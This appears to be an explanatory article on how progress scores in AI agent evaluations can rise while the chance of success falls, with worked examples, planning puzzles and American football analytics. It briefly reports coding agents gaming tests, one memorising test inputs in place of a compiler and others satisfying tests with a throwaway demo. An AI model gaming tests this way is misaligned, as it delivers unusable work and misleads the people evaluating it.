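# When visible progress toward a goal lowers the chance of reaching it in agent evaluations

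## What does it mean for progress to lower the chance of success?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands or clicking through a website, and using the results to choose its next action. Software called the harness turns the model's output into tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. Developers now give agents jobs that take hundreds of actions, and people watching a job want to know how it is going before it ends. The amount of work that appears done can mislead them, because an agent may complete a quarter of a task, then half, then three quarters, and each time be less likely to finish than it was before.

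A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to success, failure or the end of the budget. Anthropic calls this a trial. A *step* is one action and the response to it. The *budget* is the limited resource a run may use, such as steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the budget into an internal part, mainly the tokens the model generates, and an external part, which is what the agent's actions commit in the world, such as dollars, weeks or warehouse space. Under its definition, a run that exceeds its token cap stops there and counts as a failure. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, and 518 of the 660 runs that fell short ended because the 90-minute limit ran out while the agent was still working.

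A *milestone* is an intermediate state that an evaluator can check and that counts as part of the task, such as a passing test. A *progress score* combines the milestones into one number, usually from 0 to 1, for how much of the task appears done. *Partial credit* is a progress score that a benchmark awards to a run that did not succeed. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the progress score is the share of a task's checklist items that pass. An item fails automatically if another item it depends on has failed, and the task counts as solved only at a score of 1. Li and colleagues instead use a weighted average of subtask scores. Neither formula includes the remaining budget, so two runs that have reached the same milestones get the same score even if one has an hour left and the other a minute.

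*Success probability*, written V(s, b), is the chance that a run will succeed from its present state s with its remaining budget b, given how the agent will act from then on. The state is everything the work so far has left behind, both in the files and in the agent's own record of what it has tried. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the budget in the same way for agents that answer questions with search tools. An action a uses C(a) of the budget, leaving b − C(a).

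A simple experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows why b has to be considered along with s. They trained a program on a small grid with two goals and three moves per attempt. When the program wasn't told how many moves were left, it always headed for the closest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time, and incurred a penalty for every move. When it was told, it stayed where it was if it couldn't reach either goal in time. Someone who sees only a progress score is in much the same position as the first program, because they can't tell whether there is enough time left to reach the goal.

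A step's *value added* is V after the step minus V before it. American football analysts judge plays by a closely related number, and in reinforcement learning V is an example of a value function.

### Four failing tests

Suppose an agent has 12 steps to make four failing tests pass. If only three pass, it fails the task. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, also gives no partial credit. According to Anthropic, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

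The agent can either patch a single test or search for the cause that all four failures share. A patch takes 3 steps and always fixes one test, but no patch can fix the fourth. A search takes 4 steps and has a 50% chance of success, and if it succeeds, all four tests pass. We assume that each search has the same chance of success regardless of earlier patches and searches, and that a failed search changes nothing except the number of steps left.

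Because of the fourth test, success requires one successful search. So if the agent does nothing but search from now on, V depends only on how many searches still fit. Call that number n: the remaining steps divided by 4, rounded down. The run fails only if all n searches fail, so

V(s, b) = 1 − (1/2)^n

With all 12 steps left, the agent has time for three four-step searches. All three fail with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the chance of success, V, is 87.5%. One patch uses 3 steps and leaves 9, enough for two searches, so V falls to 1 − 1/4 = 75%. A second patch leaves 6 steps, enough for one search, and V falls to 50%. A third leaves 3 steps, too few for any search, so V falls to 0.

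Meanwhile, each patch raises the progress score by 25 points, from 0 to 25, 50 and then 75%, while the value added is −12.5, −25 and then −50 percentage points. The losses double because each patch removes one search, and a search matters more when fewer others remain. At 75%, the highest score short of success, the agent can no longer succeed.

The numbers in the example are invented, but real agents do work in the right place and still miss the cause. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They found 12 tasks that no agent solved even though the reference fix changes at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In one of these tasks, a plotting library doubles a figure's resolution every time a user with a high-density screen saves and reloads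 it, and the reference fix is three lines in the code that saves the figure. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures to gaps in architectural reasoning and domain knowledge. Their result doesn't show that these agents would have found the cause if they had spent their steps differently, so it supports the "cannot patch it" half of the example better than the "ran out of steps" half.

### The answer depends on who continues

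The 87.5% figure applies to an agent that searches from then on. An agent that always patches whatever it can before searching will use 9 of its 12 steps on three patches and have 3 left, too few for a search. Its chance of success was zero from the start, so no patch lowered it.

The *continuation policy* is the way of acting that an evaluator assumes for the rest of the run. It may be the agent's own, another agent's or the best possible. In this example, the best possible policy is to search every time, since only a search can bring success and patches only take up room that searches could use. Here is V for that policy and three others. One agent tosses a coin at every turn to choose between a patch and a search. Another, stronger agent always searches, and its searches never fail.

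| Patches made | Steps left | Progress score | Always searches | Tosses a coin | Stronger searcher | Always patches first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 87.5% | 57.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 9 | 25% | 75% | 43.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The coin-tosser's 57.8% comes from working backwards. If its first move is a patch, its chance of success becomes 7/16. If its first move is a search, its chance becomes 23/32, which is 1/2 for immediate success plus 1/2 × 7/16 for recovering after a failure. The average of the two is 37/64, or 57.8%.

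For the stronger searcher, the first two patches don't lower the chance of success, and the third reduces it to zero. A patch's effect therefore depends on the policy, and the same patch can lower the chance of success by 12.5 points, by 14 points or not at all.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with step-by-step mathematics. They score a step by how much it changes the likelihood that a "prover" reaches the correct final answer. The prover is a policy that continues from that step, and it may differ from the model that wrote the step. Useful and useless steps both score about zero if the prover is so capable that it can finish from nearly any step, or so weak that it can finish from almost none. The table has both cases: the stronger searcher's first two patches, and everything in the last column.

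The agent that always patches first is somewhat of a straw man, but the pull toward the visible subgoal is real. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose among listed actions and assign a probability to each. The tasks were set in a text-based household, and one might be to put a heated mug on a side table. In 116 situations, the agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to heat, cool or clean. A model called JEV put 63.8% of its probability on setting the object down at once and 14.6% on the actions that had to come first. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal and left only the heating, cooling or cleaning, the share on those actions rose to 77.6%. JEV could therefore identify the necessary step, but it mostly favored the easier one when placement was part of the goal.

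The chance of success depends on which policy the agent is assumed to follow for the rest of the run. To forecast how the run will end, an evaluator should assume the agent's own policy, including its bad habits. That assumption works oddly for assigning blame, because an agent whose habits doom it from the start never lowers its chance of success by following them. Assuming the best possible policy avoids this problem, but it blames the agent for losing chances it would never have used. Both estimates are legitimate for different purposes, so a figure such as "75% likely to succeed" is incomplete unless the evaluator states which policy it assumes. *AgentPRM* (2025), which defines value functions for language-model agents as expected future success, includes the policy π in its notation, V^π.

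### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Someone who remarks that a step "cost the run 12 points" could mean any of three things.

The simplest definition is value added, the change in the chance of success (V) from before the step to after it. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, build their training method on this difference, on the grounds that an action can satisfy a local constraint and still make the task less likely to succeed. But the difference includes luck. Suppose the agent with 12 steps searches and the search fails. It has 8 steps left, enough for two more searches, so V is 75%. That is a drop of 12.5 points, the same as the first patch causes, even though searching was the agent's best move. Had the search worked, V would have risen to 100%, so searching leaves V unchanged on average, whereas the patch always lowers it by 12.5 points.

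The two moves can be told apart by comparing each step with another the agent could have taken at the same moment, before either outcome is known. If searches follow in both cases, a patch leads to a 75% chance of success and a search to 1/2 × 100% + 1/2 × 75% = 87.5%. The patch's shortfall of 12.5 points equals the size of its value added, −12.5 points, because the assumed policy would have searched anyway. For the agent that always patches first, the two numbers differ. Its first patch leaves V at 0, but if it were made to search once before returning to its habit, it would succeed half the time. (In the other half, it would spend its last 8 steps on two patches and fail.) The first patch is therefore 50 points worse than a search, even though it doesn't lower V.

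One can also compare the state the agent has reached with the same state and the budget unspent. With three patches in place and 3 steps left, V is 0 for the agent that searches from then on; with three patches in place and all 12 steps back, it is 87.5%. No run gets such a refund, but imagining one splits the value added into two parts. If a step of cost c leads from state s to state s′, then

V(s′, b − c) − V(s, b) = [V(s′, b) − V(s, b)] − [V(s′, b) − V(s′, b − c)]

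The first bracket is how much the work would have raised the chance of success if it had used none of the budget, and the second is how much using that budget lowered the chance. For the first patch, these are 0 and 12.5 percentage points, so the whole loss comes from the budget it used.

A small change to the example makes both bracketed terms nonzero. Suppose the agent learns enough about the code from the first patch that a later search takes 3 steps instead of 4. With all 12 steps, four of these shorter searches would fit and V would be 93.75%. The patch used 3 steps, so only three searches fit in the remaining 9 and V is 87.5%. The work raised V by 6.25 points and the steps it used lowered V by the same amount, so the patch breaks even. If the same patch had taken 4 steps, only two of the shorter searches would fit in the remaining 8 and V would be 75%, so the patch would be a mistake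 even though it brings the agent closer to the cause.

### Progress that costs too much, and signals that never were progress

The 4-step patch is real progress, but it uses too many steps. If those steps were returned, V would be higher than before the patch. The patches in the original example are slightly harder to classify. They do make the tests pass, which is part of what the user wanted, but they don't help the agent reach full success, so returning the steps would only restore V to its starting value. In both cases the progress score accurately reflects the work done.

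Visible progress is sometimes not progress toward the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine the same features. Every leading agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but hidden scores lagged. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution is under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. Instead of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A larger budget would not turn that table into a compiler, because it contains no part of one. Similarly, in *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests satisfied them with a throwaway demo and left the library the user had requested unused or missing.

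A signal can also be nearly uninformative without any trickery. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents add features in successive stages, and 73.8% of stages end with the agent's own tests passing. Those stages pass the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for all stages and 45.2% for stages that end with the agent's own tests failing. Learning that an agent's own tests pass should therefore raise an evaluator's estimate of the chance of passing the hidden tests by only 2.3 percentage points.

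The two faults need different fixes. Hidden tests that combine features would expose the memorised compiler, but they wouldn't help with the agent that has three patches and 3 steps left, because its three passing tests are sound. In that case, the evaluator has to look at the remaining budget and how the agent is likely to use it.

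## How can a step that moves the task forward make success less likely?

The imaginary refund split a step's value added into the worth of the work and the worth of the budget it used, but it valued the work as if the agent still had its whole budget. To see how a step can hurt, it is more useful to value the work at the budget that really remains:

gain from the new state = V(s′, b − c) − V(s, b − c)

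cost of the budget spent = V(s, b − c) − V(s, b)

A step's value added is its gain minus what the agent would have lost by sitting idle while c of the budget ran out. That loss is the same for every step of that size. For the first patch in the four-tests example, the gain is still 0 and the loss is 12.5 points. A search has the same loss but gains 25 points when it works and 0 when it fails, so it breaks even on average.

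The two splits differ when a step helps only later. Under the refund, the 4-step patch that shortens later searches added 6.25 points. In the 8 steps that actually remain, two searches fit whether or not they are shortened, so the gain is 0 even though the agent has learned something true about the code.

Under the best possible policy, extra budget never hurts, because the agent can leave it unused. A step therefore lowers V if it makes the state worse, or if it improves the state too little to make up for the budget it uses. Some steps make the state worse while raising the progress score. These are odder, but people who write planning programs have known about them for half a century.

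### Easy goals in the wrong order

The standard example, which planning researchers call the Sussman anomaly, comes from Gerald Sussman's MIT thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). The thesis describes HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures and wrote a new one when none fitted the problem.

Three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C sits on A, and B stands by itself. The goal has two parts: A on B, and B on C. The agent moves one block at a time and can move only a block with nothing on it. Suppose the progress score is the share of the two parts that hold, so it starts at 0. The smallest number of moves needed to reach the goal starts at 3. The table below shows both numbers after each move on three routes.

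| Move | Clearing A, then building upward | Putting A on B as soon as possible | Putting B on C at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to table: 0%, 2 needed | C to table: 0%, 2 needed | B onto C: 50%, 4 needed |
| 2 | B onto C: 50%, 1 needed | A onto B: 50%, 3 needed | B to table: 0%, 3 needed |
| 3 | A onto B: 100%, done | A to table: 0%, 2 needed | C to table: 0%, 2 needed |
| 4 | | B onto C: 50%, 1 needed | B onto C: 50%, 1 needed |
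| 5 | | A onto B: 100%, done | A onto B: 100%, done |

Putting B on C is the only opening move that raises the score. It also buries A under two blocks instead of one, so the agent now needs four more moves instead of three. With a budget of four moves, the agent can't finish after this opening because only three moves remain. Three would have been enough from the starting position, so the entire 100-point drop in the chance of success comes from the new position and none of it from using up a move. With a budget of five, the opening does no harm because the agent has time to undo it.

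*CAST* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on games, uses this count of remaining work in place of a progress score. A solver finds the shortest solution before and after each move, and the move's score is the number of steps by which that solution gets shorter. An optimal move scores +1, a wasteful one 0, and a harmful one less than 0. Moving B onto C therefore scores −1 and moving C to the table scores +1, although only moving B onto C raises the progress score.

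*Interacting Goals and Their Use* (Tate, 1975) describes how two planners of the time got this wrong. STRIPS took the goals one at a time, assuming they wouldn't interfere. It used five operations where three would do, because it put A on B too early and had to take A off again to free B, put B on C, and then put A back on B. HACKER kept a list of the goals it had achieved and checked whether a later action violated one. When that happened, it tried the goals in the opposite order, which also violated one. It then allowed the violation and ended up with the same five operations as STRIPS.

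Finding the short plan therefore takes more than detecting that a step has undone earlier work, or swapping the two goals. The short plan first clears A, which isn't one of the goals, then puts B on C before returning to A. Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, found it by moving the precondition that caused the clash to the front of the queue. The household agent that sets a mug down before heating it has a smaller version of the same problem, and it can also recover if it has enough steps left.

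Tate mentions another small case, swapping the values of two computer registers, X and Y, where a mistake is harder to undo. Copying Y into X achieves half the goal, because X now has its correct final value, but it also erases the value that Y was supposed to receive. Unless the program saved a copy of that value beforehand, no later operation can recover it.

### Dead ends

*PushWorld* (2023), a set of puzzles about pushing objects, distinguishes conflicts from deadlocks. A conflict occurs when reaching one goal too early may prevent the agent from reaching another, and a deadlock occurs when an action has effects that the agent can't reverse. After a deadlock, V(s′, b) is 0 for every budget b, so restoring the whole budget doesn't make success any more likely.

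Sokoban is the usual place to look for deadlocks. The player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets, but can't pull them. In this map, # is a wall, P the player, B the box and T the target:

```
#######
#.....#
#.....#
#PB.#T#
#..####
#######
```

In one level of a box-pushing puzzle, the box starts three squares from the target. Pushing it one square to the right brings it closer but loses the level, because the box then has a wall on its right and another below it. The player would need to stand where the right wall is to push the box left, and where the lower wall is to push it up, so the box is stuck. The winning route starts by pushing the box up, which takes it farther from the target, then three squares right along the open row and finally down. This route takes eleven moves, five of them pushes. Anyone who measures progress by the distance between box and target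 will therefore prefer the losing push to the first push of the winning route.

A second push upward would also lose, though less obviously. The box would then be against the top wall, where the player can still slide it left and right but never bring it down again. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) lists both positions as "trap states". Sliding-tile puzzles have no such states. *PACE* (2026) notes that mistakes in them are reversible, so a wrong move only wastes time. *Sokoban* (1999), a University of Alberta talk on Sokoban solvers, draws the same contrast with the 15-puzzle and Rubik's Cube. It gives Sokoban solution lengths of 97 to 674, which leaves room for many more moves after the fatal push.

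In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents play six puzzle games through screenshots, clicks and drags. In one, Bolt Unscrew, the player releases boards by moving the screws that hold them into free holes. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a hole, and when no holes are left the level is lost, though the game doesn't indicate this. On one hard level, the agent and a verified solution both removed four boards in three moves and had two free holes left. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent filled both holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached, and it followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

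The researchers' summary is that agents judge a move by the visible progress it makes, but in Bolt Unscrew the agents were often wrong to expect any progress. A fatal move there fills the last hole without releasing anything, so a score that counted released boards would not have risen. In 28 of 55 fatal moves, the agent justified the move by wrongly predicting that a board would come loose. These moves are good examples of an agent using up the capacity it needed to finish, but they are weaker examples than the Sokoban push of a score rising while the chance of success falls.

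Good players also reach dead ends. The one human in the study reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, a higher rate than the agents' 173 of 439, but still completed every level by restarting and changing the opening. When Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6-Sol on 24 lost boards without a hint, it recovered from only 8. In two thirds of the runs, it attributed the rejected moves to something like a missed click.

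### Taking the most progress on offer

All of these traps catch a greedy agent, one that always picks the step with the best immediate score. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any scoring rule that prefers action *a* to action *b*, and any number M, however large, one can build a task of two or more steps in which *a* leads to a return of zero while the best plan earns at least M. The proof applies even to sophisticated scoring rules, as long as the rule scores only the step itself and not what follows.

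That is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often greedy choice does harm in practice. Wang and colleagues tested greedy choice on questions that a model answers by following a chain of links through a database of facts. They planted traps, which were links that scored well immediately but led to a poor region. When the model chose each link by its immediate score, it took the trap on the first move 55.6% of the time and recovered after its first error in 5.4% of cases. Simulating a few moves ahead cut the trap rate to 23.6%. Their method, FLARE, also uses the simulated outcomes to revise the value of the first move. It cut the trap rate to 17.8% and raised the recovery rate to 29.7%. Keeping several candidate paths but ranking them by the same immediate scores raised the trap rate to 71.9%.

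The traps were included deliberately, so the 55.6% figure is weak evidence of how common they are in ordinary work. The default model was also LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The more informative result is probably from an intervention in which the researchers forced the first move. The methods performed equally well when that move was correct, and all of them failed when it was the trap.

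*PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) tested a rule that takes the step with the most progress per unit of budget, and the rule performed very badly. The system handles a task with a team of models. A coordinator splits the task into subtasks and gives each to a role, such as analyst or coder. At each step, a router picks one of nine models, from 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters, to fill the role. A predictor in the router estimates how much each model would raise the progress score.

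The test used HumanEval Plus, a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short function, with a target average of 4,800 joules of GPU energy per task. The full method passed 93.0% of tasks and averaged 4,796 J. When the router used the same predictor but chose the model with the most predicted progress per unit of energy, it passed 17.7% and averaged 7,797 J.

According to Li and colleagues, the simple rule kept choosing low-energy models that weren't capable enough for the step. The work stalled, the team tried to recover, and the router again chose a low-energy model. The rule did worse than using the smallest model for everything, which passed 19.1% at 5,952 J. Using a 35-billion-parameter model for everything passed 97.1% at 5,443 J, which is over the target but well under what the rule consumed.

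Cheap models as such weren't the problem, since the full method gave 84.3% of its calls to that same smallest model. It differs in how it decides when to pay for a stronger one. For each candidate model it computes

score = K(1 − g)ŷ − Q(E − Ē) − w_T·T − w_E·E

Here ŷ is the predicted gain in progress, g the current progress score, E and T the energy and time the call would take, and K a fixed weight. The factor 1 − g makes a gain count for more when more of the task remains. Q is a running total of how far earlier tasks exceeded the average energy target Ē, so the more they exceeded it, the more a call's energy use counts against it. The weights w_T and w_E grow exponentially with the share of this task's time and energy budgets that the run will have used after the call.

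Subtracting cost from predicted gain can also rank models differently than dividing gain by cost. If a weak model has a predicted gain of 0.02 at a cost of 1, and a strong one has a predicted gain of 0.30 at a cost of 20, dividing gain by cost ranks the weak model higher, 0.02 to 0.015, however much work is left. Subtraction ranks the strong model higher whenever the extra 0.28 of progress is worth more than the extra 19 units of cost.

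That may be most of the explanation. Dropping the budget weights from the full method lowered the pass rate only to 87.8%, dropping Q lowered it to 92.7%, and dropping the progress predictor altogether lowered it to 89.0%. None of these omissions alone brought it near 17.7%. But Li and colleagues didn't test division with the other terms restored, and the figures come from a single run on one set of short coding problems, so the exact cause is uncertain.

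### Useful steps that show no progress

Moving C to the table was the right first step, even though it left the progress score at 0. Much of what a competent programmer does also helps without immediately raising a progress score.

Suppose a bug is in one of four files, each equally likely. Trying a fix in one file takes 3 steps and works only if it's the right file. Reading the error log takes 2 steps and identifies the file. With 6 steps left, an agent that starts fixing right away can try two files, so its chance of success is 50%. If it reads the log first, it has 4 steps left, enough to fix the right file, so its chance is 100%. Using 2 steps to read lowers the chance by 25 points, because the agent then has time to try only one file, but knowing which file to fix raises it by 75. Reading the log therefore has a value added of +50, even though no test has changed from failing to passing.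 With only 4 steps left, reading the log would be a blunder, because it would leave too few steps for any fix and lower the chance from 25% to 0%.

The value added of +50 applies to an agent that would otherwise try a fix without reading the log. The best possible policy would read the log anyway, so an evaluator who assumes that policy gets a value added of 0 for reading it. That evaluator can see the benefit of reading only by comparing it with trying a fix first, which would have lowered V from 100% to 50% on average.

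Writing a test can similarly raise the chance of success. Suppose a fix takes 3 steps and works half the time, and the agent can't tell whether it worked. With 8 steps left, it can make a fix and submit it, for a 50% chance. A test that shows whether the fix worked takes 2 steps, which leaves room for two attempts and raises the chance to 75%. This requires the test to be right, which is a strong assumption given the *FeatureArc* result that an agent's own passing tests barely predict whether the hidden ones pass.

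Results from the puzzle agents suggest that models handle such steps worse than steps that leave a visible result. In Nut and Bolt, where finished stacks stay on the screen, GPT-6-Astra needed 65 changes to the board from a position where the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts. In Bolt Unscrew, where the player must protect an empty hole, the human did better than Astra, and the hard tier was the only one of the 16 objectives that Astra failed to complete with clicks and drags alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that the contrast is based on one human.

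Most steps that show no progress are useless. In Maze Paint, another of the six games, a player paints cells by sliding across them and can reach the last few only by sliding over paint. Late in the level, even in successful attempts, about half of the valid moves painted nothing new. In successful attempts, 6% of moves returned to an exact earlier position, compared with 30% in failed ones. A flat score therefore doesn't show whether the agent is preparing or going in circles, but a record of the states it has already visited helps distinguish the two.

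Undoing work is the extreme case, because it lowers the score. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back To Move Forward*, trained agents to restore an earlier state of a game and continue with a short note on what they had learned from the abandoned attempt. Because the agent keeps that knowledge, the run as a whole doesn't return to its earlier state. Every run had 60 model calls in total, including those that wrote the notes, so rewinding had to help enough to make up for the calls it used. In MineSweeper, success rose from 58.8% without rewinding to 63.5% with it, and to 95.3% when the agent could make up to three attempts guided by its notes.

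The larger jump comes partly from the extra attempts, and a failed attempt at MineSweeper can reveal where a mine is. The best competing method reached 70.8% under the same three-attempt rule, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole jump. The option to rewind did little by itself. Adding it to an untrained model with a plain prompt changed the MineSweeper score from 3.5% to 3.1% and the Sokoban score from 6.0% to 5.5%. To benefit from rewinding, an agent has to recognize that a branch is failing and bring back a usable lesson. It also needs an environment that can be restored. A coding agent can usually restore its files through version control, but an agent that has emailed a customer can't undo that.

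## How did American football learn to value a play by more than the yards it gains?

Football analysts worked on this problem long before agent evaluations existed. For decades, people judged a play by the yards it gained, which everyone could see and count. Analysts then turned to expected points, which measures the scoring a position tends to lead to, and to win probability, which also depends on the score and the time left. Win probability is football's version of V, and a team's win probability can fall when it scores.

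### Downs, points and the clock

Two teams defend opposite ends of a 100-yard field. The team with the ball, the offense, has four plays, called downs, to move it 10 yards. If it succeeds, it earns a first down, which means four new plays. "Third and 7" is the third play of a set with 7 yards still to go. If the fourth play falls short, the opponent takes over where the play ended, so teams usually kick on fourth down. A punt gives the opponent the ball farther from the end the kicking team defends, and a field goal, a kick between two posts at the opponent's end, scores 3 points.

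A team scores a touchdown by getting the ball across the opponent's goal line. A touchdown is worth 6 points plus a try for an extra point, which teams usually make, so analysts tend to count it as 7. The rarest score is the safety, which gives the defense 2 points for trapping the offense behind its own goal line. After a touchdown or field goal, the scoring team gives up the ball by kicking it to the other team.

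A game has two 30-minute halves. The clock keeps running after many plays, and in the NFL, the professional league, the offense can wait up to 40 seconds before starting the next one. Each team can stop the clock three times per half by calling a timeout. If the opponent has no timeouts left, a team with a new first down can use up about two minutes by having its quarterback kneel three times, which ends each play at once. Kneeling gains no yards or points, but it is often the best play for a team that is slightly ahead near the end of the game.

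### From yards to expected points

A three-yard gain on third and 2 earns a team four new downs, but the same gain on third and 7 usually leads to a kick. Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2018) use these two plays in *nflWAR* to show why yards are a poor measure of success. Yards are like a progress score because they measure how far the ball has moved, but not what the team still has to do or how many plays it has left.

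Virgil Carter was an active quarterback when he made the first estimate of how many points a field position is worth. He was also a graduate student at Northwestern University, where Robert Machol was his professor, according to theScore's *How one NFL advanced statistic is going mainstream*. Carter's wife, Judy, helped by coding 53 variables for each of 8,373 plays from the first half of the 1969 season, according to Sports Illustrated's *Handy Pair of Brainy Bengals* (1972).

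Carter and Machol (1971), in *Operations Research on Football*, wanted the value of a first down at each point on the field. The difficulty was that many possessions end without a score, and the opponent then has the ball somewhere. They gave that result the negative of what a first down there is worth to the opponent. If x and y are distances from the goal line that the team with the ball is attacking, then

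E(x) = 7·P(touchdown) + 3·P(field goal) − 2·P(safety) − 7·P(opponent's touchdown) − Σ E(y)·P(opponent takes over at y)

Each value depends on the others, so 99 possible yard lines give 99 equations with 99 unknowns. Carter and Machol had too few plays for that, so they divided the field into ten strips and solved ten equations. They estimated that a first down was worth −1.2 points in the strip farthest from the target goal line, 2.4 points 45 yards away and 6.0 points in the closest strip. A negative value means the opponent can expect to gain more from the coming scores than the team with the ball. They warned that the figures could be off by several tenths of a point.

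There is a simpler way to get such a number, which is to look up who scored next. Palmer (1983), in *Analysis of Strategy*, did this for 162 first downs near midfield. The offense scored next with 55 touchdowns and 46 field goals, and the opponent with 28 touchdowns and 11 field goals. In the other 22 cases nobody scored before the half ended. In today's notation, the *expected points* of a situation x are

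EP(x) = Σ pts(k) · P(next score is k, given x)

where k runs over seven outcomes: a touchdown (7 points), a field goal (3), a safety (2), no score before the half ends (0), and the opponent's safety, field goal or touchdown (−2, −3, −7). Palmer left out the 22 cases without a score, and his counts then give (7×55 + 3×46 − 7×28 − 3×11)/140, or 2.1 points. If they count as zeros, as they do in later models, the value falls to 1.8.

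*Expected points added* is EP after a play minus EP before it. Palmer found that the value of a first down rises in a nearly straight line, from −2 at a team's own goal line to 2 at midfield and 6 at the opponent's goal line. Losing the ball where it lies therefore lowers a team's expected points by four anywhere on the field. At midfield the team goes from 2 to −2, and at its own goal line from −2 to −6. Coaches traditionally played cautiously near their own goal line because they thought a turnover did more damage there, but Palmer concluded that this caution was usually unjustified.

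Carroll, Palmer and Thorn (1988), in *The Hidden Game of Football*, brought these ideas to a wider public, which was not very receptive. The economist David Romer (2005) tested them more rigorously in *Do Firms Maximize?*, using play-by-play records of 732 games to examine whether teams choose well on fourth down. When a team faces fourth down 2 yards from the goal line early in the game, a field goal is an almost certain 3 points and a try for a touchdown has about a three-sevenths chance of 7, so the two have equal expected immediate points. But if the try fails, the opponent starts near its own goal line, where a first down is worth about −1.6 points to it. Romer calculated that the try is the better choice if it works more than about 18% of the time, and that it raises the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Teams in his sample faced this choice nine times and kicked a field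 goal each time.

Teams were similarly cautious elsewhere. They kicked on 959 of the 1,068 first-quarter fourth downs where Romer's analysis favored going for it. Carter and Machol had given the same advice about fourth downs near the goal line 34 years earlier. Coaches seem to have been drawn to a sure 3 points much as an agent is drawn to an easy subgoal, although Romer also considers the possibility that coaches, owners or fans simply dislike risk.

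In the late 2000s Brian Burke, then a government contractor, built a model that covered all four downs and shared it on his website. Yurko and colleagues later published a model with all of its code and data. It estimates the probability of each of seven possible outcomes for the next score from the down, the yards to go, the yard line and the time left in the half, using 304,896 plays from 2009 to 2016. Simple averages wouldn't work with that much detail, because yard line, down and seconds left in the half alone have over 7 million combinations, according to Brill, Yee and colleagues (2024) in *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*. The software of Yurko and colleagues stopped working when the league changed how it released its data, and Ben Baldwin and Sebastian Carl wrote a replacement, nflfastR. Baldwin (2020) explains in *nflfastR EP, WP, CP xYAC, and xPass models* that it also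 adjusts for changes in the game over the years.

All of these values assume a continuation policy, roughly "both sides play like average teams from here on." Brill and colleagues argue that standard estimates instead reflect a somewhat better-than-average team, because good teams run more of the plays (32%, versus 26% for bad teams) and score 0.7 more points per possession. Romer had checked for this bias by dropping the most lopsided third of his games, which changed almost none of his values by more than 0.08 points. But his check covered only first quarters and still included a range of teams, so it doesn't rule out the bias in later models.

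### Adding the score and the clock

Carter and Machol did not account for the clock in their values, but they noticed that it was a problem. In a 1970 game, Cleveland called a timeout while trying to break a tie and then threw an interception, and Oakland had enough time left to kick the winning field goal. Carter and Machol advised teams that trail by seven points or less to stop calling timeouts so early, but admitted that they had no statistics to support this.

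Expected points can't settle such questions because, near the end of a game, two choices with the same expected points can give different chances of winning. Suppose a team trails by two and has time for one play. A guaranteed field goal and a three-sevenths chance of a touchdown are both worth 3 expected points, but the field goal always wins and the touchdown attempt loses four times in seven. Early in the game, the chance of winning rises roughly in proportion to points. Romer estimated that 3 extra points in the first quarter raise it by 6.8 percentage points and 7 extra points raise it by 16.2, which is 2.4 times as much and close to the 7-to-3 ratio of the points. He therefore used only first-quarter plays.

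A team with a big lead late in the game will give up points to run down the clock. This distorts the data, since such a team often fails to score next from positions where it could have scored if it had tried. Sports Info Solutions' *A New Expected Points Model* reports that the company's older model was less accurate at the ends of halves and games, and that its fourth-quarter results depended on whether the offense was losing. Burke dealt with the problem by using only first- and third-quarter plays with the score within ten points, while Yurko and colleagues keep every play but give less weight to those with a large gap in the score. Both methods give a better estimate of the points to come, but neither helps a team that needs the clock to run out more than it needs points.

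*Win probability* is the chance that a team wins from a given situation, including the score and the time left. Palmer had already suggested in 1983 that a model could calculate it from scoring potential, score, time and field position, and according to The Scouting Academy's *Glossary Entry*, *The Hidden Game of Football* contained such a measure. Yurko and colleagues feed their expected points into the model directly. They add EP to the current lead S, which is negative for a team that is behind, to get an expected lead D = S + EP. The model is then

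log(P(win)/P(loss)) = f₁(D) + f₂(time left in half)·h + f₃(D/(T + 1)) + h·u·t_off + h·u·t_def

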